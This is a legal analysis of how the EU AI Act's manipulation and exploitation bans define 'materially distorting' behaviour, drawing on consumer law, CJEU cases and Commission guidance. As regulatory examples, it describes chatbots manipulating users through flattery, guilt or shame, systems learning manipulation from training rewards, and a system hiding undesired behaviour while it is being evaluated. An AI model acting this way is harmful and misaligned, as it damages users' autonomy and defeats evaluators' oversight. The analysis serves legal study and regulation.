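# 'Materially distorting behaviour' in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation

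## What the ban says and how its wording came about

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies directly in every member state. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Most systems face few or no requirements, while high-risk systems, such as some used by employers in hiring, must meet detailed ones. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. The original eight were manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, scraping facial images to build recognition databases, inferring emotions at work or in education, sorting people by sensitive traits using biometric data, and live biometric identification by police in public places. Several have exceptions. In July 2026 the legislators added two more bans, both on sexual imagery.

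Two of the bans in Article 5 concern influence over what people do. Article 5(1)(a), the manipulation ban, covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques on people. Article 5(1)(b), the exploitation ban, covers systems that take advantage of people's age, disability or circumstances. Both apply only if the system "materially" distorts behaviour, or is designed to, and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely.

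The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025, "the Guidelines") is the most detailed reading of these provisions so far. The Guidelines concentrate on two kinds of operator. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in a professional capacity, so someone using a chatbot privately at home is not a deployer. Providers outside the Union fall under the Act if they place a system on the Union market. Research and testing before a system reaches the market are exempt, but Article 5 still applies to systems released as open source.

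Under the penalty rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, a company that breaks Article 5 risks the Act's highest fine, up to EUR 35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for the preceding year, whichever is higher. The European Commission concluded that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because violations draw these fines and interfere the most with other people's freedoms.

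The Commission's Guidelines give its opinion of what the ban means and are not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company could follow the Guidelines and still lose in court. Sources also date the Guidelines differently. The Commission published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply, but it had approved only the content of a draft by then. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) so gives July 2025 as the date of enactment, and *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates the versions in all EU languages to 29 July.

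### The text of the two bans

The manipulation ban is one long sentence. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked, has the current wording, which breaks down into five conditions:

1. Someone places an AI system on the Union market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
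3. The objective or the effect is to distort materially the behaviour of a person or group, "by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
4. The impairment causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This happens in a manner that causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The Bundesnetzagentur stresses that the ban applies only if all the conditions are met. The drafting is not perfectly clear about failed attempts. The ban covers distortion as an "objective" as well as an "effect", but a developer who tries to distort behaviour and fails has caused no decision. Presumably the developer's aim must then include the changed decision, since otherwise the word "objective" would be redundant.

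The exploitation ban is shorter. The AI system must exploit a vulnerability that a person or specific group has because of age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The objective or effect must be to materially distort the behaviour of that person or someone in that group, and significant harm, whether to them or to somebody else, must result from the distortion or be reasonably likely to. The ban does not require any particular technique, so it could cover a system that is open about what it does. It also omits the clauses about informed decisions and about a decision the person would not otherwise have taken.

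Recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, help with interpretation but have no binding force of their own. Recital 28 gives the general reason for Article 5. As the European Commission's Guidelines summarise it, the listed practices go against the Union's basic values, such as dignity and democracy, and against the rights in its Charter. Recital 29 matters more for the two bans. Under it, the bans can apply even if the provider or deployer did not intend the significant harm, provided that the harm results from the manipulative or exploitative practice. The harm may build up over time. It may not be possible to assume intent where the distortion comes from factors outside the system and beyond the operator's control. Common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation.

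### Where the meaning of "materially distorting" is found

Article 3, which contains the Act's definitions, does not define "materially distorting". The adopted text, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has 68 numbered definitions. The nearest is "informed consent", which concerns only people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems. The amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) did not add a definition of the phrase to Article 3. It only reworded the definition of "safety component" and added two definitions of business sizes. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Article 3 has no definition of the phrase either.

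The meaning therefore has to come from Article 5(1)(a) itself, where material distortion happens "by" appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision. This wording describes how the distortion comes about and is not a formal definition. It appears only in the manipulation ban, so anyone applying the exploitation ban has to decide whether "materially distorting" behaviour means the same thing there.

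The explanation comes from consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 (Directive 2005/29/EC, or UCPD) prohibits traders from dealing unfairly with consumers. Under its general clause, a practice that falls short of professional diligence is unfair if it materially distorts the economic behaviour of the average consumer, or is likely to. Unlike the AI Act, the directive formally defines "materially distort", in Article 2(e).

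| | UCPD, Article 2(e) | AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour | Consumers' "economic behaviour" | The behaviour of "a person or a group of persons" |
| Means | A commercial practice | An AI system using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| Impairment | "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an informed decision" | "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" |
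| Result | A "transactional decision" the consumer would not have taken otherwise | Any decision the person would not have otherwise taken |
| Harm | None required | Significant harm, caused or reasonably likely |

The legislators copied the UCPD's wording on impairment almost word for word but changed the provisions around it. The AI Act protects anyone, including employees, patients and voters. It also covers any decision, whereas a transactional decision under the UCPD concerns buying, paying for or keeping a product, or exercising rights over it. A chatbot that talks a user out of seeing a doctor could meet this part of the AI Act's test even though nobody has bought anything.

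The ban covers many more situations than the UCPD, but its harm threshold means there is more to prove in each. Under the UCPD, a consumer authority can act against a misleading sales practice that is likely to distort behaviour, without showing that anyone suffered serious loss. In the AI Act, "likely" applies to the harm. A trader whose AI system causes only minor losses may therefore escape Article 5 and still break consumer law, since the two sets of rules are complementary under recital 29 of the Act. Courts have been interpreting the UCPD for years, and because the two laws share wording, those rulings are an obvious starting point for reading the Act.

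### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 Act

The European Commission's draft of the Act, proposed on 21 April 2021, already used the phrase "materially distort" from consumer law but left out its definition. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) quotes both of the draft's bans. The manipulation ban covered only subliminal techniques deployed "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour". The exploitation ban also used the words "in order to", and protected specific groups whose vulnerability was due to age or to physical or mental disability. Both bans required the harm to be physical or psychological. A system that used ordinary lies to trick people out of their savings would have been outside the manipulation ban, both because the lies were not subliminal and because the loss was financial.

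The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the directly elected European Parliament then each adopted a position on the proposal. European Sources Online dates the Council's position to 6 December 2022. The Council replaced "in order to" with a test of objective or effect, so that intent was no longer required. It also added "reasonably" before "likely" and extended the exploitation ban to cover people in a specific social or economic situation. It still limited the manipulation ban to subliminal techniques and kept the restriction to physical or psychological harm.

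Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 and rewrote much more. Its text also had a test of objective or effect. It added "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" techniques to subliminal ones and brought in the UCPD's definition, which requires that a person's ability to make an informed decision be appreciably impaired and that the person take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. Much of this was written before the vote, since the late April draft in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) has the same wording for the manipulation ban. Parliament also extended that ban to the behaviour of groups and to harm suffered by groups. It replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm", so financial harm now counted, but minor harm of any kind no longer did.

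Parliament's version of the exploitation ban would also have covered a person's known or predicted personality traits, a category that suits systems that profile their users far better than age or disability does. The final Act leaves it out. Parliament's version of the manipulation ban had an exception for approved therapeutic uses of subliminal techniques, whereas the final Act deals with medical treatment in recital 29.

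The negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July. The agreed manipulation ban is largely Parliament's text, with the Council's phrase "reasonably likely" added. The exploitation ban combines the Council's list of vulnerabilities with Parliament's "significant harm", and it protects individuals as well as groups. The 2026 amending regulation from the Council of the EU leaves both bans unchanged.

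### The criticism of the 2021 draft

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the draft bans to "have little practical impact". They found the Commission's examples close to fantasy: an inaudible sound in lorry cabs that pushes drivers to work longer than is safe, and a talking doll that leads a child into dangerous challenges.

Their objection to the intent requirement was practical. They used an account of manipulation on which manipulators always act intentionally, but few vendors would admit to intending to distort anyone's behaviour, and a vendor could sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. They gave the example of spyware that its makers pass off as a way for parents to track their children. The words "or the effect" meet most of this objection, because an authority can now start from what a system does to people rather than from the vendor's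 motives. They meet it less fully in the manipulation ban, where the techniques still have to be "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive, than in the exploitation ban, which has no such word. The European Commission now expects providers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation, but this expectation appears only in its non-binding Guidelines.

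Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had more complaints about the harm requirement. They argued that harm can build up without any single event serious enough to prove, and that the draft ignored harm to groups. They also objected that its preamble ruled out a presumption of intent where the distortion came from factors external to the system. They thought this would excuse harm arising from the way a system and its users interact, such as discriminatory ratings on a dating app. The legislators responded to each complaint in part. They added cumulative harm to recital 29 but not to Article 5, and harm to groups to the manipulation ban but not to the exploitation ban. They kept the passage on external factors, but it now refers to factors that "may not be reasonably foreseeable", which makes it a weaker excuse for a provider who could have foreseen the problem.

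The legislators did, however, raise the threshold of harm. Any physical or psychological harm would have sufficed under the 2021 draft, but the final text requires significant harm. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had suggested looking at Canada's privacy law for businesses, under which an organisation may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Such a standard would have removed the need to prove harm, but the final text contains nothing like it. They had also argued that the draft added little to the UCPD, because the harm requirement cancelled much of the effect of extending the rules to non-economic decisions. The final text covers significant harm of any kind, which has, if anything, increased the overlap, since the directive already dealt with financial loss to consumers.

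They also raised a problem that the final wording of Article 5 does not resolve. One company's system may classify people by their emotional state, and a different company may then use the classification to harm them. Both bans describe a single AI system that manipulates or exploits people, and it is hard to tell from the text which company would be responsible for the harm.

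## When behaviour counts as materially distorted

Suppose a chatbot persuades a man with chest pains not to see a doctor. To find that it materially distorted his behaviour, an authority must work out what he needed to know to make an informed decision, whether the chatbot appreciably impaired his ability to make one, and whether he would otherwise have seen a doctor. The European Commission covers these points in a few dense paragraphs of its Guidelines and takes much of its reasoning from consumer law.

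### Informed decisions, impairment and the counterfactual

In the European Commission's interpretation, people make an informed decision only if they know and understand the relevant information, including their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. The man with chest pains would need to know what a doctor could do for him, what might happen if he stayed at home, and that the chatbot might be steering him.

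The ban concerns the ability to make an informed decision, not whether each decision is in fact informed. On a strict reading, an informed decision would require knowing how the system might affect you, and most decisions involving AI would fail that test because few people could explain what a recommendation system does to their choices. Someone who ignores clear information still has the ability to make an informed decision, but someone who believes a system's lies may not, even if the truth was easy to find. In a UCPD case about a business that gave one customer wrong information, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) thought it irrelevant that the customer could have found the right information elsewhere, according to Eubelius' *The non recurring communication of erroneous information to one single consumer*.

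The European Commission defines appreciable impairment as a substantial reduction in a person's ability to make informed and autonomous decisions, which excludes minor or negligible effects. The word "autonomous" does not appear in Article 5(1)(a), but it matters because a user who gives in after a system has worn down her resistance may have all the facts and yet has arguably not decided freely. The Commission's Guidelines also cover interference with the way people form opinions and beliefs, so the impairment can begin long before any decision. In *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the think tank Future of Privacy Forum calls a similar passage about subliminal techniques "highly subjective" and expects that authorities may have difficulty applying it.

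The counterfactual part of the test requires that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Guidelines loosen this slightly by also mentioning causing people to "behave in a way" that they otherwise would not. The addition matters for habits, because a person who talks to a chatbot until four in the morning may never have decided to stay up, and a company could object that the Act's own text requires a decision.

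Consumer law offers a partial answer, because it counts small decisions. In *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013), Italian supermarkets advertised a laptop at a promotional price, but a customer who went to the shop during the promotion found it unavailable. The CJEU held that a "transactional decision" includes the decision to enter the shop, because it relates directly to the decision whether to buy. The directive's definition also includes deciding not to act. If courts read "decision" in the AI Act as broadly, it could include opening an app again or staying away from the doctor.

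### Objective and effect

The provider or the deployer may have the objective of distorting behaviour. The European Commission adds that the AI system itself may have it, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with implicit objectives that nobody programmed.

The objective is different from the system's "intended purpose", which is the use for which the provider offers it. A company is unlikely to describe its chatbot as a tool for manipulation in the instructions or sales material. The Guidelines give the example of a chatbot that flashes brief visual cues and embeds inaudible signals in advertisements to push people into very harmful financial decisions. An authority can infer the objective from such design features, without a written admission from the company.

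A distorting effect is enough, even if nobody intended it. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that its provider built to encourage a healthy lifestyle. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits users' individual vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions.

The Guidelines always require a plausible causal link between the technique and its effect on behaviour, but not proof that anyone's behaviour changed. It is enough that the system is capable of distorting behaviour, judged objectively from the circumstances of the case, the available science and information about how the system affects people in real life.

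This reading stretches the text, because the AI Act, unlike the UCPD, applies "likely" only to the harm. A company could therefore argue that an "effect" must already have happened, and that "causing them to take a decision" requires a decision that somebody took. The best answer is probably that Article 5 forbids companies even to place such a system on the market, when it may not yet have any users. If an authority had to wait for a changed decision, it could not stop a dangerous system at that stage unless it could show a manipulative objective.

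Even so, the Guidelines treat "likely" and "capable" as equivalent, although many persuasive systems are capable of distorting somebody's behaviour and far fewer are likely to do so.

### Whose decision-making counts

Under the UCPD, a practice is judged by its likely influence on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The European Commission adapts this test for the AI Act. When a system affects a group, authorities should ask whether it is likely to appreciably impair the decision-making of an average individual within the targeted group. If this is difficult or ineffective, for instance because the manipulation is highly personalised, they may look at specific individuals instead.

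The choice of benchmark can decide a case, because a system that profiles its users could target only the very credulous or naive, and might look harmless if judged by its effect on the average user. Consumer law does not protect such people against practices that would distort only their behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum also doubts that the average consumer's perspective helps much with highly personalised messages.

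The individual perspective closes this gap but is harder for providers to apply, because they can test a product on a sample of typical users before launch but can hardly test it on every person who might react unusually. Much also depends on how an authority defines the group. The average user of a popular chatbot differs from the average user who talks to it for five hours a night, and the Guidelines give no rule for choosing between them.

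### What the consumer cases add

The European Commission cautiously calls the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive a possible "source of inspiration" for interpreting material distortion, and relies on three judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union.

It cites the CJEU's *Canal Digital Danmark* (2016) for the rule that a practice need only be likely to affect the average consumer's decision. (The paragraph it cites is about legal costs, but the rule does appear elsewhere in the judgment.) The case concerned whether marketing for television subscriptions had made the full price clear enough. Subscribers paid DKK 99 or 149 a month, plus a card fee of DKK 389 every six months, which made up between 30% and 40% of their total cost. The court held that splitting a price and highlighting one part is misleading if it is likely to give the average consumer a false impression of a good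 price and to change the consumer's decision. For the second condition, it is relevant that the less visible part makes up a significant share of the total. The court also stressed that the average consumer is not a statistical concept. National courts must judge for themselves how a typical consumer would react, and need no survey showing that a certain percentage were misled.

In *Trento Sviluppo*, the CJEU held that false information makes a practice misleading only if it is also likely to cause the consumer to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The Guidelines cite the case for a different point, that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it badly. The directive does provide for that, but the court was not deciding that question. Its holding is more useful for the AI Act, since a chatbot's lie does not materially distort behaviour if it was unlikely to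 change what anybody did.

In *Compass Banca*, decided in November 2024, an Italian bank offered borrowers insurance against risks unrelated to their loans and had them sign both contracts at the same time. Customers could refuse the insurance, but the Italian competition authority thought the presentation exploited a framing bias, as many customers believed the two products came as one package. It fined the bank EUR 4.7 million. An Italian court then asked the CJEU whether the average consumer should still count as a rational economic actor.

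The Guidelines mention the CJEU's reply that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, but they leave out the rest of its answer. As Hinrichs and De Hert (2025) explain in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, the influence of a bias is not enough to make a practice unfair. It must be "duly established" that, in the specific situation, the practice affects the average consumer so much that it materially distorts their behaviour. Hinrichs and De Hert consider this a rather high threshold. If the CJEU applied it to the AI Act, an authority that had shown only that a system could exploit a bias would probably lose.

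Courts can fairly easily apply the general method of these rulings to decisions that have nothing to do with buying. They can ask how a typical patient or voter would be likely to react, just as they ask about a typical shopper.

Outside commerce, courts can ask the same questions as in consumer cases, but the shortcuts that make the method manageable are harder to transfer. In *Canal Digital Danmark* the CJEU could assume that price is, in principle, a decisive factor for consumers, and for some offers the UCPD contains an exhaustive list of the information traders must provide. No such list exists for decisions such as whether to see a doctor, leave a partner or vote. Other areas of law offer little help either. The legal scholars Schebesta and Purnhagen, whose research goes up to May 2019, found that only the UCPD had produced a substantial body of case law on the average consumer.

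### The exploitation ban

According to paragraph 113 of the Guidelines, the exploitation ban does not require appreciable impairment because the people it protects already have a reduced capacity to make informed decisions. The European Commission reasons that their vulnerabilities lead them into behaviour that other adults might be able to protect themselves against. For example, it would make little sense to require proof that a toy impaired a six-year-old's ability to weigh the risks of climbing a bookcase, since that ability is already limited at that age.

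The explanation fits children better than it fits poor people. Someone deep in debt may fully understand the terms of a ruinous loan and take it because they have no other way to pay the rent. Their options are limited, but not necessarily their ability to assess them. Omitting the impairment requirement is also useful here, though for a different reason from the one in the Guidelines.

It is less clear what remains of the test. The Guidelines call for both bans to be interpreted in the same way apart from this difference, but their explanation of material distortion in the manipulation ban relies largely on impairment. Without the impairment requirement, an authority still has to show a substantial impact on behaviour and a plausible causal link between the exploitation and that impact. Article 5(1)(b) also lacks the counterfactual clause, but some comparison seems unavoidable, as an authority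 can hardly call behaviour distorted without an idea of what it would have been otherwise. In the toy example, the authority would have to show that the toy got the child to climb, or was likely to, but would not have to show what the child understood. The requirements of vulnerability and significant harm, which the next section covers, also apply.

### The line with lawful persuasion

The ban does not apply to advertisers, doctors or teachers who try to change what people do, as long as they use what the European Commission's Guidelines call lawful persuasion, which they describe as influence that is transparent and respects people's autonomy. A system may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should explain its objectives and functioning, give relevant and accurate information, and leave people able to evaluate it. Manipulation, by contrast, mostly works covertly and often exploits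 psychological weaknesses.

Under the Guidelines, consent and compliance with other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, can also count in a system's favour. Another indication they give is who benefits, since manipulation often serves the manipulator at the other person's expense, while persuasion is supposed to benefit both. This last indication is weak, because plenty of ordinary advertising benefits the seller more than the buyer and is not banned.

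The European Commission gives two sales examples that distinguish persuasion from manipulation. The first is a system that makes personalised recommendations with transparent algorithms and lets users set their preferences, which the Commission treats as persuasion. The second, which it treats as manipulation, is a system that secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. In the second case, the shopper knows the product and the price, but not that the system chose the price and the moment because she was upset, so she lacks some of the information she needs to make an informed decision.

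Whether the impairment is appreciable would depend on facts such as how strongly her mood affected the purchase and whether she would have bought the product anyway. Even if she would not have, buying an overpriced pair of shoes is hardly significant harm. The practice would then count as manipulation in the Guidelines' sense but still fall outside the ban, and the matter would be left to consumer and data protection law.

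The other test case is a language course that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn faster. The European Commission does not consider it manipulative if the course is open about this and users freely choose to take part. Although Article 5(1)(a) contains no general exception for consent, consent bears on whether the decision was informed. Learners who agreed in advance cannot perceive each stimulus, but they know that the stimuli exist and what they are for. Their consent would presumably not cover hidden cues that push them towards a more expensive subscription.

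Without consent, the same lessons would be manipulative under the Guidelines, but the ban probably would not apply. The learners may have remembered more vocabulary than they otherwise would, but it is hard to name a decision that the technique changed, let alone a significant harm that it caused.

A system can materially distort behaviour even if it is open about what it does. Recital 29 also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist, and the Guidelines say that a chatbot or deepfake may distort behaviour even when people are told it is AI.

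### Is the test too vague?

Neither the Act nor the Guidelines set a numerical threshold for "materially" or "appreciably". Replacing "appreciable" with "substantial" doesn't make the test more precise. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the two bans set a high threshold with some "highly subjective elements". heise online's *AI Act in practice* describes operators as uncertain because of the Act's undefined terms and open wording.

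The European Commission's explanation of material distortion is also somewhat circular. The technique and the material distortion are separate conditions of the manipulation ban, but the Commission explains distortion as involving a degree of coercion, manipulation or deception that goes beyond lawful persuasion. An authority that follows this explanation too closely could prove the technique and then treat the distortion as proven as well. Authorities need separate evidence of the effect on people's decisions, because otherwise the second condition would add nothing to the first.

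Nobody can observe what a person would have done without the chatbot. The man with chest pains may sincerely say that he would have gone to the doctor, but he may also have been putting it off for weeks.

The usual reply is that consumer law has long applied the same words case by case. In a case about computers sold with pre-installed software, the CJEU left the national court to decide whether the seller had appreciably impaired buyers' ability to make an informed decision. The national court had to consider that the seller had told buyers they could choose a similar computer of another brand without the software. Judges routinely make assessments like this, and a fixed numerical threshold would not suit either a television subscription or a medical chatbot.

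This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can apply the test. It also makes the counterfactual problem much less serious, because consumer law requires showing only what a typical person would be likely to do, not what a particular customer would have done. Experiments can provide the same kind of evidence for AI systems by comparing people exposed to a technique with people who were not. The reply is weakest for personalised manipulation, where the Guidelines allow authorities to consider an individual instead of the typical person. Authorities that do so face the full counterfactual problem of establishing what that individual would have done.

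Even under the UCPD, with its long history of case law, Hinrichs and De Hert expect national courts to differ over when a bias has materially distorted behaviour. That is a bigger worry under Article 5, because its maximum fine is over seven times what Compass Banca had to pay. The consumer rules may also change, since the European Commission's review of consumer law on digital fairness covers the UCPD. If the review leads to a different understanding of the average consumer, courts will have to decide whether the wording the AI Act borrowed changes its meaning too.

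## The other conditions: technique, vulnerability and significant harm

A system that distorts someone's behaviour breaks one of the bans only if it does so through a banned technique or by exploiting a listed vulnerability, and the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act does not define the techniques, vulnerability or significant harm. The most detailed definitions available come from the European Commission.

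### The three techniques

In psychology, a subliminal technique uses a stimulus that people do not consciously perceive, such as an image flashed too briefly to notice. The European Commission uses the term more broadly, for any technique that can influence people while they remain unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. Its examples include masked sounds, hidden images, drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another, and altering users' sense of time so that they become impatient or dependent.

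This definition closely matches the broader of two by Bermúdez and colleagues, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommended. The narrow definition requires the person to be unaware of the stimulus, while the broad one requires only that they are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how it works or its effects on their decisions and beliefs. The Commission adopted the broad definition in substance but loosened it slightly. Bermúdez and colleagues required a technique to "aim at" influencing behaviour, whereas the Commission requires only that it be capable of doing so.

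The choice of definition matters most for chatbots. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that it is difficult to prove that a chatbot uses subliminal techniques, since people chat in ordinary text and know that they are doing so. Under the narrow definition, that would probably rule chatbots out. Under the broad one, a chatbot that flatters a user before recommending a subscription might qualify, because he can read every word without realising how the flattery affects him. But few people realise how a good advertisement affects them either, so the broad definition would rely mostly on the other conditions to separate manipulation from ordinary marketing.

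The Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as those that are designed, or objectively aim, to influence or control behaviour in a way that undermines people's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. The Commission's examples are persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data and background audio that makes people anxious.

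The Commission does not read "purposefully" as requiring a human purpose. An AI system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because people rate its answers higher when it uses them. The system then deploys the technique even if nobody at the company wanted it to.

Franklin and colleagues suggest how to identify purpose in an AI system without guessing at its mental states. They first look at incentives, asking whether influencing people increased the system's reward in training. They then use a behavioural test for intent, under which a system intends an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to it, and benefits from it. They also consider covertness, meaning how little people know about how the system is trying to change them. An app that sends guilt-inducing messages whenever users try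 to leave, and does so because such messages kept people online during training, would be a good candidate for purposeful manipulation.

The Commission did not adopt this test. It also does not require a technique to be covert, since the ban can cover techniques that people notice but cannot resist. Franklin and colleagues themselves concede that covertness is an imperfect sign of manipulation, because a guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target recognises it.

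Manipulation that is "merely incidental" does not count as purposeful, provided the provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. This proviso is a little odd, because whether a technique has a purpose should not depend on how careful the provider was. The best explanation is probably that a pattern of manipulation stops being incidental once the provider could have found and corrected it but left it in place.

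Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the objective or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in ways that undermine their autonomy. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to scam people, and a system that recognises when it is being evaluated and hides its undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends. Franklin and colleagues had also listed the second example as deception, but they defined deception as an intentional act by the system.

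The Act bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and it is unclear whether "purposefully" also applies to "deceptive". The Commission reads the phrase broadly, treating deceptive techniques as a separate category that requires only a deceptive effect. Many hallucinations, the false statements that generative AI produces without anyone intending it, would therefore qualify if the Commission did not exclude them. It says that they "may not" count, particularly if the provider has informed users of the system's limitations and built in safeguards. The system must also not be intended for, or deployed in, sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely, so providers of medical chatbots cannot rely on this exclusion.

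### The closed list of vulnerabilities

The Commission defines vulnerability broadly, as any cognitive, emotional, physical or other susceptibility that can affect people's ability to make informed decisions or otherwise influence their behaviour. But the exploitation ban applies only if the vulnerability is due to one of the grounds the Act lists.

Age covers children under 18 and older people, and disability covers long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. "A specific social or economic situation" is harder to define. Recital 29 mentions people living in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. The Commission adds that temporary circumstances, such as unemployment, heavy debt or migration status, may also count.

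The system must also exploit the vulnerability, which means making use of it in a harmful way. An app that blind people cannot operate is inaccessible, but it does not exploit their disability. A system does not automatically exploit poor people because biased training data led it to disadvantage them. However, the Commission would treat the provider as exploiting them if the provider knew about unlawful discrimination and the significant harm likely to follow, and did nothing. Companies cannot avoid the ban by using a proxy for a vulnerability. Advertising predatory loans in low-income postcodes can count as exploitation, whereas targeting people by their brand of phone generally does not.

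The exploitation ban's list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness. The Commission reasons that anyone may be lonely, so loneliness is not specific to a social or economic situation. A company that exploits an adult's loneliness may still break the manipulation ban, but an authority would have to prove a banned technique and an appreciable impairment, neither of which the exploitation ban requires. The exploitation ban may still protect a lonely child if the system exploits a susceptibility that comes with age. Where both bans seem to apply, the Commission looks at the dominant aspect of the practice. The exploitation ban applies if the system targets a listed group or aims to exploit its vulnerabilities, and the manipulation ban applies if the practice works regardless of those vulnerabilities.

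Several scholars consider this view of vulnerability too narrow. Galli and Novelli (2024), in *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, find that the Act largely follows the traditional view of vulnerability as a trait or state of certain people and groups. Oxford University Press' *Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) instead describes vulnerability as part of being human, because everyone depends on others and in some relationships that dependence exposes them to greater power imbalances and risks. Rebrean and Malgieri (2025), in *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act*, criticise the Act's references to vulnerability as fragmented and ambiguous. They propose a layered framework to guide authorities in applying the bans and the rules on high-risk systems, according to Leiden University's *eLaw presents two papers on fairness and vulnerability in AI* (2025).

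The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026), a data policy think tank, makes a practical case against an open-ended concept of vulnerability. It argues that vulnerability is subjective and changes over time, as when people recover from an illness or fall into debt. Organisations that had to avoid exposing vulnerable people to certain content might start collecting sensitive data about everyone to find out who is vulnerable.

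This practical argument is a better reason for a closed list than the Commission's explanation for leaving out loneliness. Almost anyone can lose a job or become disabled, and most people grow old, but the Act protects people in these situations anyway. The practical argument is weaker for chatbots, though, because users often tell them they are lonely, so no one has to infer it.

### What makes harm significant

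The harm can be physical, which includes damage to property, psychological, or financial and economic. These harms often occur together, as when an addictive app makes someone anxious and the anxiety keeps them awake. The Commission gives several factors for deciding whether harm is significant:

- how severe it is, judged by objective and observable effects
- its context, including the person's existing state and any accumulation over time
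- its scale and intensity, including how many people it affects
- how vulnerable those people are
- how long it lasts and whether it is reversible

Bruises and temporary discomfort usually do not count as significant harm, while serious injuries and suicide clearly do. Short-lived effects may count if they occur frequently, and harm that most adults could tolerate may be significant for a child. When there is uncertainty, the Commission recommends a precautionary approach for the groups that the exploitation ban protects.

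The hard cases are in between, especially for psychological harm, which the Commission admits is more difficult to measure. The Commission derives its factors by analogy with other areas of EU law, but the two judgments it cites concern protected nature sites and give little guidance on when anxiety becomes significant harm.

The Commission wants authorities to consider how many people a system harms, but it also requires the effects on individuals to be significant in each case. On this reading, a system that tricked a million people out of five euros each would probably fall outside the Article 5 ban, even though the total loss would be large.

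Harm to people who never used the system also counts. Unlike the manipulation ban, the exploitation ban does not mention harm to groups, but the Commission relies on recital 29 to read the two consistently. If a chatbot radicalises people in a precarious situation, an authority can therefore consider the harm to those they might attack.

### Causation, foreseeability and safeguards

A plausible causal link must connect the technique or exploitation to the distorted behaviour, and that behaviour to the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this link should count as a separate condition, although the Commission does not list it as one. The harm need not have happened yet, provided it is reasonably likely.

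To decide whether harm is reasonably likely, the Commission looks particularly at whether the provider or deployer could have foreseen it and took appropriate measures against it. It recommends being open about how the system works and its limits, giving users control, complying with other laws and following industry standards. Deployers must not bypass the provider's safeguards. Harm from external factors does not count if the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee them. For instance, a provider may be unable to foresee that events in a user's private life will make them depressed.

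Article 5 does not mention safeguards, but effective ones can make significant harm unlikely enough that the text of the ban no longer applies. It is much less clear that safeguards should excuse a company if significant harm remains likely despite them. The Commission's Guidelines sometimes come close to recognising a defence of reasonable care, which a court might not accept.

### The well-being chatbot, one fact at a time

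The Commission's example of a well-being chatbot that gets users to exercise without rest or water involves every condition of the manipulation ban. Suppose a company offers this chatbot in the Union, and the chatbot has learned that users who are ashamed of their bodies train harder when it plays on their shame.

Playing on shame is a manipulative technique, and it is purposeful in the Commission's sense because the chatbot does it systematically, whatever the company intended. The shame appreciably impairs users' ability to weigh the risks, so they train in ways they otherwise would not. Some could have a heart attack. The causal link is plausible because one can reasonably expect some users to follow the advice, and the company has taken no appropriate precautions. The ban applies even if no user has had a heart attack yet.

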